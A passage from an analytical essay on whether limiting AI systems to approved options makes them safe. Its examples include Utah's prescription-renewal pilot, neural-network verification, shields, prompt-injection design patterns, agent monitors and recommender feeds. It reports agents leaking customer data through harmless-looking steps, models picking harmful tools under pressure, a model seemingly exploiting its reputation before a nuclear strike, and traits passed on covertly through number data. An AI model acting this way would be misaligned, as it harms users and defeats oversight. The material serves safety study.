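- Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, the AI should ask about signs of bleeding, new interacting drugs and surgery. Any "yes" should send the patient to a physician. The patient should also have current laboratory values on file and see a physician at about day 90.
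- The AI should never renew short courses of steroids by itself, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at day 60 and every three months afterwards.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.

These proposals are hard to reconcile with the claim that the list had already dealt with the problem. According to the memorandum, kidney tests matter for patients on metformin, liver tests for those on statins, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder for those on a common type of antidepressant. Metformin, several statins and several of these antidepressants are on the list. So are ibuprofen and naproxen, two of the painkillers that make bleeding more likely in someone who takes apixaban. People can approve apixaban and either painkiller without wanting one patient to take both.

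The office's better argument is that ordinary practice is no more careful. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization, and busy clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Requiring full records from Doctronic would hold it to a higher standard than some of its human competitors. The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and medical history matters most in long-term illness. Still, the argument seems a fair reason to run a supervised pilot. But it concerns how well people and AI each judge cases, and it would be just as strong if there were no list.

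The proposals show two ways to make premise 2 true. Removing flecainide shortens the list, so the system needs less information. Keeping apixaban with conditions leaves a useful drug available, but someone has to check whether the conditions hold. The list was supposed to make records less important, but the state needs them more as it keeps more drugs.

Both methods miss some harms. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient and check for other problems. Even when renewing the drug is right, the patient can miss a blood-pressure check that a visit would have included.

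In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but seven months after launch the pilot was still in its first phase. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot's first term was due to end in October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to extend it. By then the state's wider experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

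Nolla's system may diagnose mild acne and prescribe approved creams and gels. It must block or refer certain patients, including those who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne. Before the state relaxes its review of a pilot of this kind, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no exclusions over hundreds of cases. Doctronic's renewals would fall short of 95% agreement if only the first reviewer's judgments counted, but would reach it if the second reviewer's were included.

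### Five advisories for an aircraft

Nobody can list all the ways in which patients differ, but an approved option can also be wrong for the case when the relevant facts are few. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, needs only seven: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are too close in altitude, and the system's previous advisory. It can issue five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The list is easy to approve, yet each advisory is sensible in some situations and might cause a collision in others.

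Engineers first stored the scores for each advisory in a table of more than two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. A network might give good advice at a million test points and bad advice somewhere between them, so testing could not settle whether the networks were safe.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) looked for proofs instead. They wrote rules that the networks should obey and had a solver search for violations. For one rule, the solver looked for any situation in which an intruder was straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft, but a network rated "clear of conflict" best. If the solver can prove that no such situation exists, the rule holds at every point in the specified range, including points nobody tested.

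The search is difficult because each network contains 300 units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once the solver sets each unit to on (positive input) or off (negative input), the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check. But there are 2^300 possible combinations of settings, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex therefore delays the choice by temporarily allowing values that break a unit's rule. It corrects these violations one by one and considers "on" and "off" separately only for units that need repeated correction.

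Most of the rules held, but some searches ran out of time and others found violations. In one violation, the other aircraft was far above or below and the previous advisory was a weak left turn. The network should have continued that turn or declared the conflict clear, but it gave another advisory from the approved list, which contained every advisory it could give.

Verification tools have improved greatly since then. The ACAS Xu rules are now a standard exercise in an annual competition for these tools, and the leading entrants settle nearly all of them within about two minutes each. The same tools can check image classifiers with millions of parameters, though usually only for small changes to a particular picture.

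Proofs about single advisories do not rule out a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters, in which each advisory changes the situation for the next. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flew straight, and still found collisions.

Aviation also has an advantage over medicine, because engineers can define "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of angles and speeds, which nobody can do for "she is playing down her symptoms."

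### Menus that change with the case

Proving properties of a network checks one selection rule, and engineers have to repeat the work whenever they retrain the network. Another approach is to repair premise 2 by letting the menu depend on the case. Let A(c) be the set of options whose harm in case c is at most the tolerated level t. If the system can choose only from A(c), the original guarantee holds again, even for a hostile chooser.

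*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers compute a separate program, called a shield, from a safety rule and a model of how the world can respond to each action. The shield can either give the AI a list of safe actions at every step or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice.

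To illustrate the computation, suppose a tank's water level must stay between 1 and 10 litres. Each minute a controller either opens a valve, which raises the level by 1 or 2 litres, or closes it, which lowers the level by 1 or 2. The shield allows opening only at 8 litres or below and closing only at 3 or above. The controller always has at least one permitted action, and between 3 and 8 litres it can choose either. The level stays within its limits whatever the controller learns to do.

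An action that is safe now may lead to a state with no safe action left, so the computation has to look ahead. Suppose the level had to stay between 1 and 3 litres. At 2 litres, opening the valve might take the level to 4 and closing it might take it to 0, so the computation rules out 2 as a starting level. It then rules out 1 and 3, because at each of them the only action that keeps the level within the limits might lead to 2. No safe starting level remains, so no shield can protect this tank.

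The proof is about the model, so it applies to the real tank only if the model covers everything the tank can do. If a surge in pressure can add 3 litres in a minute, opening the valve at 8 litres may bring the level to 11. The same happens if the gauge shows 8 litres when there are 9, even if the valve behaves as expected. The safety rule limits only the water level, so the proof doesn't cover water hot enough to scald someone.

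A more pessimistic model helps with some of this. If engineers allow for changes of up to 3 litres, the shield permits opening only at 7 or below and closing only at 4 or above. This protects against larger surges but gives the controller less freedom. When engineers know the probabilities, they can also have the shield block any action that is much riskier than the safest one available, as Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) do in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. The shield then no longer guarantees that nothing will go wrong.

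Utah's proposed conditions for blood thinners work like a shield, but they are written by hand and lack the proof. Apixaban remains an option as long as the patient reports no bleeding and has recent laboratory results on file. These conditions rely partly on the patient, who may not know that black stools can be a sign of bleeding, or may forget to mention ibuprofen bought at a supermarket.

The conditions also leave the AI less to choose. When the only question is whether to renew, a rule for when renewal is allowed largely determines the answer. Someone has to write that rule, test it on real patients and revise it when it fails, and approving the list was supposed to save that work.

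## Agents that act from a fixed menu

A system that renews prescriptions stops after answering one request, but an agent keeps acting, and each action can change the situation in which it chooses the next one. So far, premise 3, that approved options stay acceptable in sequence, has mattered only as a warning that two safe answers may be unsafe together, but an argument for light oversight of agents depends heavily on it.

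Suppose people review and approve each of the ten actions on an agent's menu, and the agent then takes 20 steps. It can carry out 10^20 different sequences of those actions. Reviewing every sequence, at five minutes each, would take one person about 10^15 years.

Many of these sequences differ only in order. Ignoring order and counting only how often the agent used each action leaves 10,015,005 combinations, which would still take more than 400 years to read full-time. Order usually does matter, though. For example, an agent that deletes a folder before backing it up, rather than after, loses the contents.

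Board games show how a short list of legal moves can allow plans that nobody foresaw. In chess, White has 20 possible first moves, and there are 119,060,324 ways to play the first three moves on each side. In Go, players place stones on a board of 361 points, and it would be odd to call any of those points unacceptable in itself. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play there. The stone proved useful much later, and AlphaGo won.

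At worst, a surprising plan in Go makes someone lose a game. People want agents partly because agents can find plans that people would miss, so a safety argument can't depend on such plans not occurring.

### The action-selector pattern

Premise 3 is easy to satisfy if the agent takes only one step, or if nothing it learns from one step can affect the next. The strongest engineering case for fixed menus relies on this. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) address instructions that an outsider has planted in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can reliably ignore such instructions. They propose restricting the agent so that planted instructions cannot trigger any harmful action, even if the model would have followed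 them.

The simplest of the six designs is the *action-selector pattern*. A language model translates the user's request into one or more predefined actions. Ordinary software carries out the actions and does not return the results to the model.

Their example is a customer service chatbot with three actions:

- Retrieve a link to the customer's last order.
- Refer the customer to the settings panel to change their password.
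- Refer the customer to the settings panel to change their payment information.

If a customer writes, "My card is about to expire and the bank has sent me a new one", the model should pick the third action. The software then shows the customer where to go. The model doesn't read the order page or the settings panel, so their contents can't influence it.

This menu is also small enough for people to review every sequence. If the chatbot can use each action at most once, there are 3 sequences of one action, 6 of two and 6 of three. Someone could study all 15 in 75 minutes. They would find little to worry about, since each action only shows the customer something without changing their account.

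The model can still pick the wrong action under this pattern. A customer who writes, "Somebody is buying things on my account", needs to change their password quickly, but the model might send a link to their last order. With these three actions, such a mistake wastes a few minutes. If the menu also let the model cancel the last order, it could cancel something the customer wanted.

The chatbot also becomes less useful. Suppose a customer asks it to change the delivery address if the order hasn't been sent yet. The model would have to read the order's status before choosing an action, which the pattern forbids. A programmer could add a single action that checks the status and changes the address, but only if they had anticipated the request. In a longer case study about a furniture shop, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider comparing each message with a list of approved requests and acting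 only if the match is close enough. They note that this would wrongly block reasonable requests the developers hadn't anticipated.

Letting an agent see the result of each action before it chooses the next greatly increases the number of strategies it can follow. Suppose an agent with three actions takes three steps, and each action can produce one of two results. Without feedback, the agent has 3^3 = 27 possible plans. With feedback, its strategy has to specify an action for the first step, one for each of the two results that might follow, and one for each of the four possible pairs of results after that. That is seven choices, so there are 3^7 = 2,187 strategies. For ten actions and 20 steps, the number of strategies is 10 to the power of 1,048,575. Feedback doesn't increase the number of possible action sequences, which is still 10^20, but it means nobody can know at the start which sequence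 the agent will carry out.

### How a menu opens

Menus usually become more open-ended gradually. A programmer might start with fixed actions and then add a template, such as a database query with a blank for the order number. Templates multiply the number of items to check, as the blanks for medicines and doses did at the clinic, but software can still restrict each blank to a list of permitted values.

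The next step is a free-text parameter, which the system fills with its own words. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that is asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before reading anything else, it commits to reading the calendar and then writing an email to the boss's address. Nothing in the calendar can add a third action or change the address. But the model writes the body of the email after reading the calendar, so an instruction planted there could still change what the boss reads. Approving this plan fixes the actions and the recipient, but the email could still say anything a language model can write.

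A menu gives an agent the most freedom when it contains general actions, such as pressing a key or running code. A keyboard has about a hundred keys, each unobjectionable on its own, but an agent that can press them in any order can write anything. A tool that runs code gives the agent the same freedom, even though it is only one item on the menu. Franco and Gershenson (2026) point out in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that a list of approved tools offers little protection once it includes an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, because the agent can give it a program that nobody approved.

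They also prove that no algorithm can always predict whether this will happen. An agent might first run an approved tool and, if the tool ever finishes, pass a forbidden program to the interpreter. Predicting whether the agent will run the forbidden program then requires predicting whether the tool will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

Real agents have limited time and memory, so the question is answerable in principle. But Franco and Gershenson show that it is then PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for such problems. Their proofs cover every possible agent, including ones built to be hard to predict, so they don't rule out checking a particular simple one, and the chatbot with three actions is easy to check. The difficulty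 of the general problem is still a reason to be very reluctant to put an interpreter on the menu.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare wider and narrower menus of actions for an assistant that handles files on a user's computer. The assistant might have to find all tax-related documents and move them into one folder, or sort everything in a downloads folder by category.

| Design | What the assistant can do | What can go wrong |
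|---|---|---|
| Any command | All the tasks | It may delete many files by mistake, and a planted instruction could make it run anything |
| Any command, with the user's confirmation | All the tasks, but slowly | Users have to confirm commands they don't understand |
| Action selector | Only jobs that someone programmed in advance | It may pick the wrong job, but no file can mislead it |
| Plan fixed in advance | Jobs in which the choice of commands doesn't depend on earlier results | Harmless commands can combine harmfully |
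| A separate model for each file, which can answer only "yes", "no" or a category | Jobs that split up file by file | A misleading file can affect only how the assistant treats that file |

The fourth design is the most instructive for premise 3. Suppose the assistant commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Neither seems dangerous, but the assistant could use them together to find private files and put them on a public network drive. This is possible partly because it can fill in the blanks with any search term and any destination. If the only possible destination were the tax folder, the same two commands would be much safer.

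Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, tried to measure how often harmless steps add up to a violation. They gave 40 tasks in a simulated workspace to agents based on Claude Sonnet, with three to five tools per task, and recorded 357 runs averaging about eight steps. In their main example, an agent reads customer records, saves them to a working file and emails the team a summary that still contains raw customer data.

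| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Fixing code | 67 | 2 |

The high rates are probably overestimates. Most of the labels came from rules based on which tools the agent had used and how sensitive its files were, not on what it wrote, so an agent that removed every private detail before sending an email could still count as having leaked data. The gap between types of task is more believable, since communication tasks often require an agent to read private material and then send something to someone.

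### What models choose from a list

Other experiments test how AI systems behave when they must choose from a fixed list of options. A well-known early example is MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. People wrote the options, and labels show which ones involve deception, theft, killing or other harm. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained only to pursue the games' goals were the best at reaching them and also behaved unethically most often.

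In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a new set of agents on ten of the games. They scaled the number of ethical violations so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Game points | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 |
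| Trained for points, then steered away from harm | 15.6 | 100 |

All four agents had the same options, so the differences come from how they chose. The penalty during training removed most of the extra violations and lowered the score by only 7%, while steering the finished agent lowered it by nearly half. But the games' writers created the options to make good stories and never approved them as acceptable actions. The benchmark shows that having people write the options does not restrain an agent, but it doesn't test a menu that people have vetted.

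Language models also differ widely in how they choose when one of two options is harmful. In *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), a model plays a manager who can either reach a business goal by harming people or protect them and do worse on the goal. In a control set, the harm falls only on cheap, replaceable objects, so a sensible manager would pursue the goal. GPT-4o protected people in 44% of cases and pursued the goal in 97% of the control cases. Claude Sonnet 4 protected people in 96% but pursued the goal in only 13% of the control cases. The models' judgments of which options were harmful matched people's, so the problem was how they weighed harm against the goal.

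An option's name can affect whether a model chooses it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which could complete the task. The safe tool kept returning errors, the instructions warned against the harmful one, and messages pressured the model, for example with a deadline. With the same description and warnings, OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when its name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when its name sounded innocent. People who approve a menu should therefore also check what its items are called.

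A model may not choose consistently. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. But every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

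The researchers asked each question five times, shuffling the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across the five attempts. Testing a model once on each question therefore gives a poor idea of what it might recommend next time. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) also recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Those models were choosing among eleven actions in a fictional conflict.

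Jensen and colleagues also checked whether the lists had left anything out by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In half of those answers, the gap was minor, and both reviewers could match the model's own proposal to the option it usually picked. But in arms control, where the only options were to cooperate or not, all 14 "None of the above" answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A fixed menu can force a model to make a worse choice than it would have made by itself.

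These tests mostly cover single choices. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to testing premise 3. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, and on each turn they chose from 30 written options that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear war. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them.

In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, which one of the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, partly because of GPT-5.2's record. A reviewer checking the first 18 choices one at a time would have found them reassuring, but together they made the attack more surprising. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was exploiting its reputation, but the approaching deadline may be enough to explain the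 change. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one.

Newer models may choose better in all of these experiments. But even with a fixed list, each experiment showed large differences between models or between runs of the same model, and approving the list would not have revealed them.

### Harmless numbers

Some sequences carry information that a reviewer would not see even after reading every item. In 2025, researchers told a language model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then trained a second model on the rest. The second model became more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. The researchers called this effect *subliminal learning*.

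Approving numbers one by one could not have caught the preference for cats, because the preference is in the pattern of numbers across thousands of answers. A reviewer could approve all 900 three-digit numbers in an afternoon and would have no reason to reject any of them.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that needs relatively little computation because it leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of adjustments to it. In one test, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training, and in 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using adjustments of the size that worked best. When the researchers removed the standard opening instructions used in training, the figure was 12.9%. The effect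 disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of using LoRA.

Subliminal learning is therefore an unreliable way to pass on a trait, at least in the small open models that Nief and colleagues studied. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own. These experiments concern training data rather than an agent's actions, but they are an unusually clear counterexample to the idea that a sequence must be harmless if every item in it is.

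### Making sequences acceptable again

The simplest way to restore premise 3 is to keep sequences short. With ten actions and at most two steps, there are 110 sequences, which take just over nine hours to review. A limit of three steps allows 1,110 sequences, which take 93 hours, and a limit of four allows 11,110, which take 926 hours. The limit has to count every step whose effects last. If an agent takes three steps a day and Monday's changes are still in place on Friday, people need to review sequences of 15 steps.

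Longer sequences can be acceptable if the steps are independent, meaning that no step changes the effect of another. If each step does at most t of harm, then n steps do at most n × t, so n still needs a limit. A shop may be happy to let its chatbot give any customer a $10 refund, but 10,000 mistaken refunds would cost it $100,000. The file assistant with a separate model for each file comes close to independence, because a misleading document cannot affect how the other files are handled. The steps must also be independent of other agents' actions, since Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together.

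Withholding results from the agent means that the whole plan exists before the first action, so somebody can read it, though this doesn't make a bad plan good. Reading one 20-step plan may take five minutes, whereas nobody could read all 10^20 possible plans. If the plan contains free-text parameters, the reviewer also has to read what the agent wrote in them.

But reviewing every plan takes at least as much work as reviewing every reply from a language model. When an agent runs unattended, its whole sequence of actions takes effect before anyone has reviewed it or can step in. Such an agent is a generating system, even if each of its actions comes from a closed menu.

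People may also review long plans badly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

Software can do some of this work by tracking what the agent has already done. Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that records the most sensitive data an agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The monitor uses earlier runs to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. In 72 test runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms. The comparison favors the monitor because it uses largely the same rules that defined a violation. Still, a judge that sees only the current step has no record that the agent opened a confidential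 file five steps ago.

The monitor could also remove actions from the menu, much as a shield does. For instance, it could block all outgoing email once the agent has read customer records. That would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from sending the summary that the user asked for. To let the summary through and still block the leak, someone would have to read the email before it goes out.

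## Recommender systems: choosing among things people made

Someone who reads an agent's email before it goes out can catch a leak, because the leaked data is in the text. Premise 4 is that choosing among acceptable options does no serious harm. Any such harm would not be contained in a single item, so reading the items can't reveal it. The example of newspaper forecasts of a bank run was invented, but recommender systems make choices of this kind for billions of people, and researchers have measured the effects of changing those choices.

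### How a feed picks a post

When someone opens a social media app, the software first gathers perhaps 1,000 candidate posts out of many millions. Some come from accounts the person follows, and others from strangers whose posts have appealed to people with similar habits. This step is quick and rough because there is no time to examine every post.

The software then predicts how she would respond to each candidate. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of response, including whether a user would retweet a post, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Researchers call such responses *engagement*.

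The software ranks candidate posts by combining its predictions of a user's reactions into a score. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. An insult aimed at a political party has a 5% chance of getting a like from the user and a 1% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. A photo of a neighbour's dog has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.11 and appears below the insult. If an engineer cuts the value of a reply from 10 points to 2, the insult scores 0.07 and the photo 0.102, so the photo moves to the top. Nobody could discover the engineer's edit by reading the posts, because they haven't changed.

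Finally, the software records how she responds to the posts it shows her and uses those responses to improve later predictions. It has no responses to posts it hasn't shown her. If it never shows her a gardening video, its predictions may never reflect that she would have loved one, so engineers often mix in a few posts as experiments.

A feed like this is only partly a selecting system, because the set of posts it chooses from changes every second and nobody at the company approves most of them before they appear. Premise 1 is therefore false, and some of the harm feeds do comes from posts a reviewer would have rejected. Premise 4 concerns the harm that would remain if the company had read and approved every post.

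### The best of a million

Choosing is more powerful when there is more to choose from. Suppose the candidates' appeal to the woman on the bus follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let φ(x) be the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) the area to the left of x. The chance that all n posts fall below x is Φ(x)^n, and the most engaging of them lies on average

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

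standard deviations above the mean. That is about 3.2 for 1,000 posts and 4.9 for a million.

This would be good news if engagement were the same as her benefit. But suppose the two have a correlation of −0.2, so that engagement accounts for only 4% of the variation in benefit. Suppose also that engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with how angry a post is. If all three traits follow bell curves, the chosen post's average benefit or anger is the relevant correlation times its engagement, with each trait measured in standard deviations from its mean.

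| Posts to choose from | Engagement of the best post | Its anger | Its benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

All figures are in standard deviations from the average post. With a million posts to choose from, the software picks one that is, on average, one standard deviation worse for her than a post chosen at random. About five in six of the posts would have been better. Nobody designed the feed to make her angry or waste her time. A correlation of −0.2 would be easy to miss in a small test.

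Real feeds show many posts instead of one, but this makes little difference, since the top ten of 1,000 still average about 2.6. Imperfect predictions matter more. If predicted engagement has a correlation of only 0.5 with actual engagement, every figure in the table is halved. Real engagement also has a much longer tail than a bell curve, which raises the figures. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, collected posts from users' feeds in 2023. In the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts, the median post had 40 likes and the mean was 2,781. In the algorithmic feed, the median was 933.

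A short menu provides less protection than one might expect, because the effect of choosing grows slowly with the number of items. On any trait, the best of the clinic's 200 replies is already 2.7 standard deviations above the average, more than half as far as the best of a million. Approval protects patients more by making the replies alike than by reducing their number. If the doctors have removed every reply that is cold, alarming or too long, a standard deviation in tone may be too small for a patient to notice. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible when the acceptable options are nearly interchangeable, and posts on a social network are far from interchangeable.

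### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and her colleagues measured the gap between engagement and what users say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all these tweets in random order. The table gives the effect of ranking in standard deviations.

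| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

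Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet by their own account, they barely preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

Users' enjoyment of angry accounts does not explain the extra anger in the Twitter study. The chronological feed already reflected each person's choice of accounts, and the ratings captured their opinion of each tweet. Research on YouTube suggests that users' own choices do play a part there, since people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

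The obvious alternative is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering each participant's tweets, about 20 per person. The reordered timelines were less angry, but the change mostly removed hostility toward the reader's own side and left hostility toward the other side about the same. Many tweets had tied scores, and the simulation broke those ties at random. When the researchers instead favoured tied tweets that weren't hostile toward the other side, that hostility fell sharply, and readers did not see more from their own side.

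A chronological feed isn't neutral either, since it favours whoever posts most often. Anyone who claims that a ranking does harm therefore has to say which ranking it is worse than. Users' stated wishes are a reasonable standard for comparing rankings, but an imperfect one, because people may want a feed that flatters their own side.

The study covers ten tweets per feed at one moment. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats (56%, against 43%) than Twitter users in a national survey. It measured how people felt just after reading each tweet, and those feelings may have little effect on what they believe a month later.

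### The same pages in a different order

Search engines offer the cleanest test of whether ranking changes beliefs, because an experimenter can give everyone the same pages and change only their order. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) concluded from five experiments that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Participants read a short introduction to the candidates, said whom they would vote for, used a mock search engine, and then chose again.

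In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig describes the first experiment, in which three groups of 34 Americans chose between two Australian politicians they barely knew. All of them could read the same 30 pages. In the group that saw the pages favourable to candidate A first, A's votes rose from 8 to 22. In the group that saw B's first, B's votes rose from 23 to 24. In the control group, where favourable pages for the two candidates alternated, A's votes fell from 17 to 14.

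Epstein and Robertson's measure adds the two gains, 14 and 1, and divides by the 31 people who initially supported the favoured candidate, which gives 48%. Zweig objects that a search engine can favour only one of the candidates, so nobody could obtain both gains. She also shows that the measure can exceed 100% when there are three candidates.

Accounting for her objection reduces the effect but does not remove it. In a larger online study with the same politicians, 25% of one group shifted toward A and 13% of another toward B, while 6% of the control group shifted toward A. After adjusting for that drift, the ranking moved about 19% of people in each direction.

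The effect was much smaller among people who knew the candidates. The third study took place in India just before a real election, with three candidates and 2,150 participants. Zweig calculates that the rankings shifted between 2% and 4% of participants. The published figure of 20% came from leaving out people who had abandoned the favoured candidate after reading the results, and an often-quoted 80% came from one of many small subgroups. The study had no control group, so some of the shift may have come from reading about the candidates rather than from the rankings.

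People can notice that a ranking is biased and still be swayed by it. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* describes an earlier experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, in which the 8.6% who recognized the bias shifted their opinions even further, on average, than the other participants. They may have read the results more closely, which would explain both why they noticed the bias and why it influenced them more.

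The experimenters used an extreme ranking and asked for a second vote soon after the first, so the effect of an ordinary search is probably smaller. Still, moving 3% of voters from one candidate to the other in a two-way race changes the margin by six points. Every page in these experiments could have been accurate and fair to include. If a company secretly ranked such pages to decide a close election, most people would call that serious harm, and premise 4 would be false.

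### Turning a feed on and off

Experiments on social media feeds seem at first to contradict this. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization. Of two related experiments, one showed people less content from politically like-minded sources and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), neither made people's opinions less polarized.

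But Meta's users had used the algorithmic feed for years, so the experiment tested only what happens when someone turns it off. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested turning it on as well as off, on X and without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Three-quarters of them had already been using the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

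| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. Turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the policy and current events questions, but had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one.

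The last row of the table may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists, and some people followed those accounts. Someone who later returns to the chronological feed still sees everything from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

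If this explanation is right, the results from Meta do not rule out an effect from its algorithm, because some of that effect may have survived in the list of accounts each person followed. The explanation also weakens the defence that people choose what they see by choosing whom to follow, since the algorithm influences that choice too.

Another explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Users had to choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were slightly older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the chronological group may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as a stronger wish for control. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. About 15% of participants said they hadn't consistently used their assigned feed, which probably makes the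 measured effects too small.

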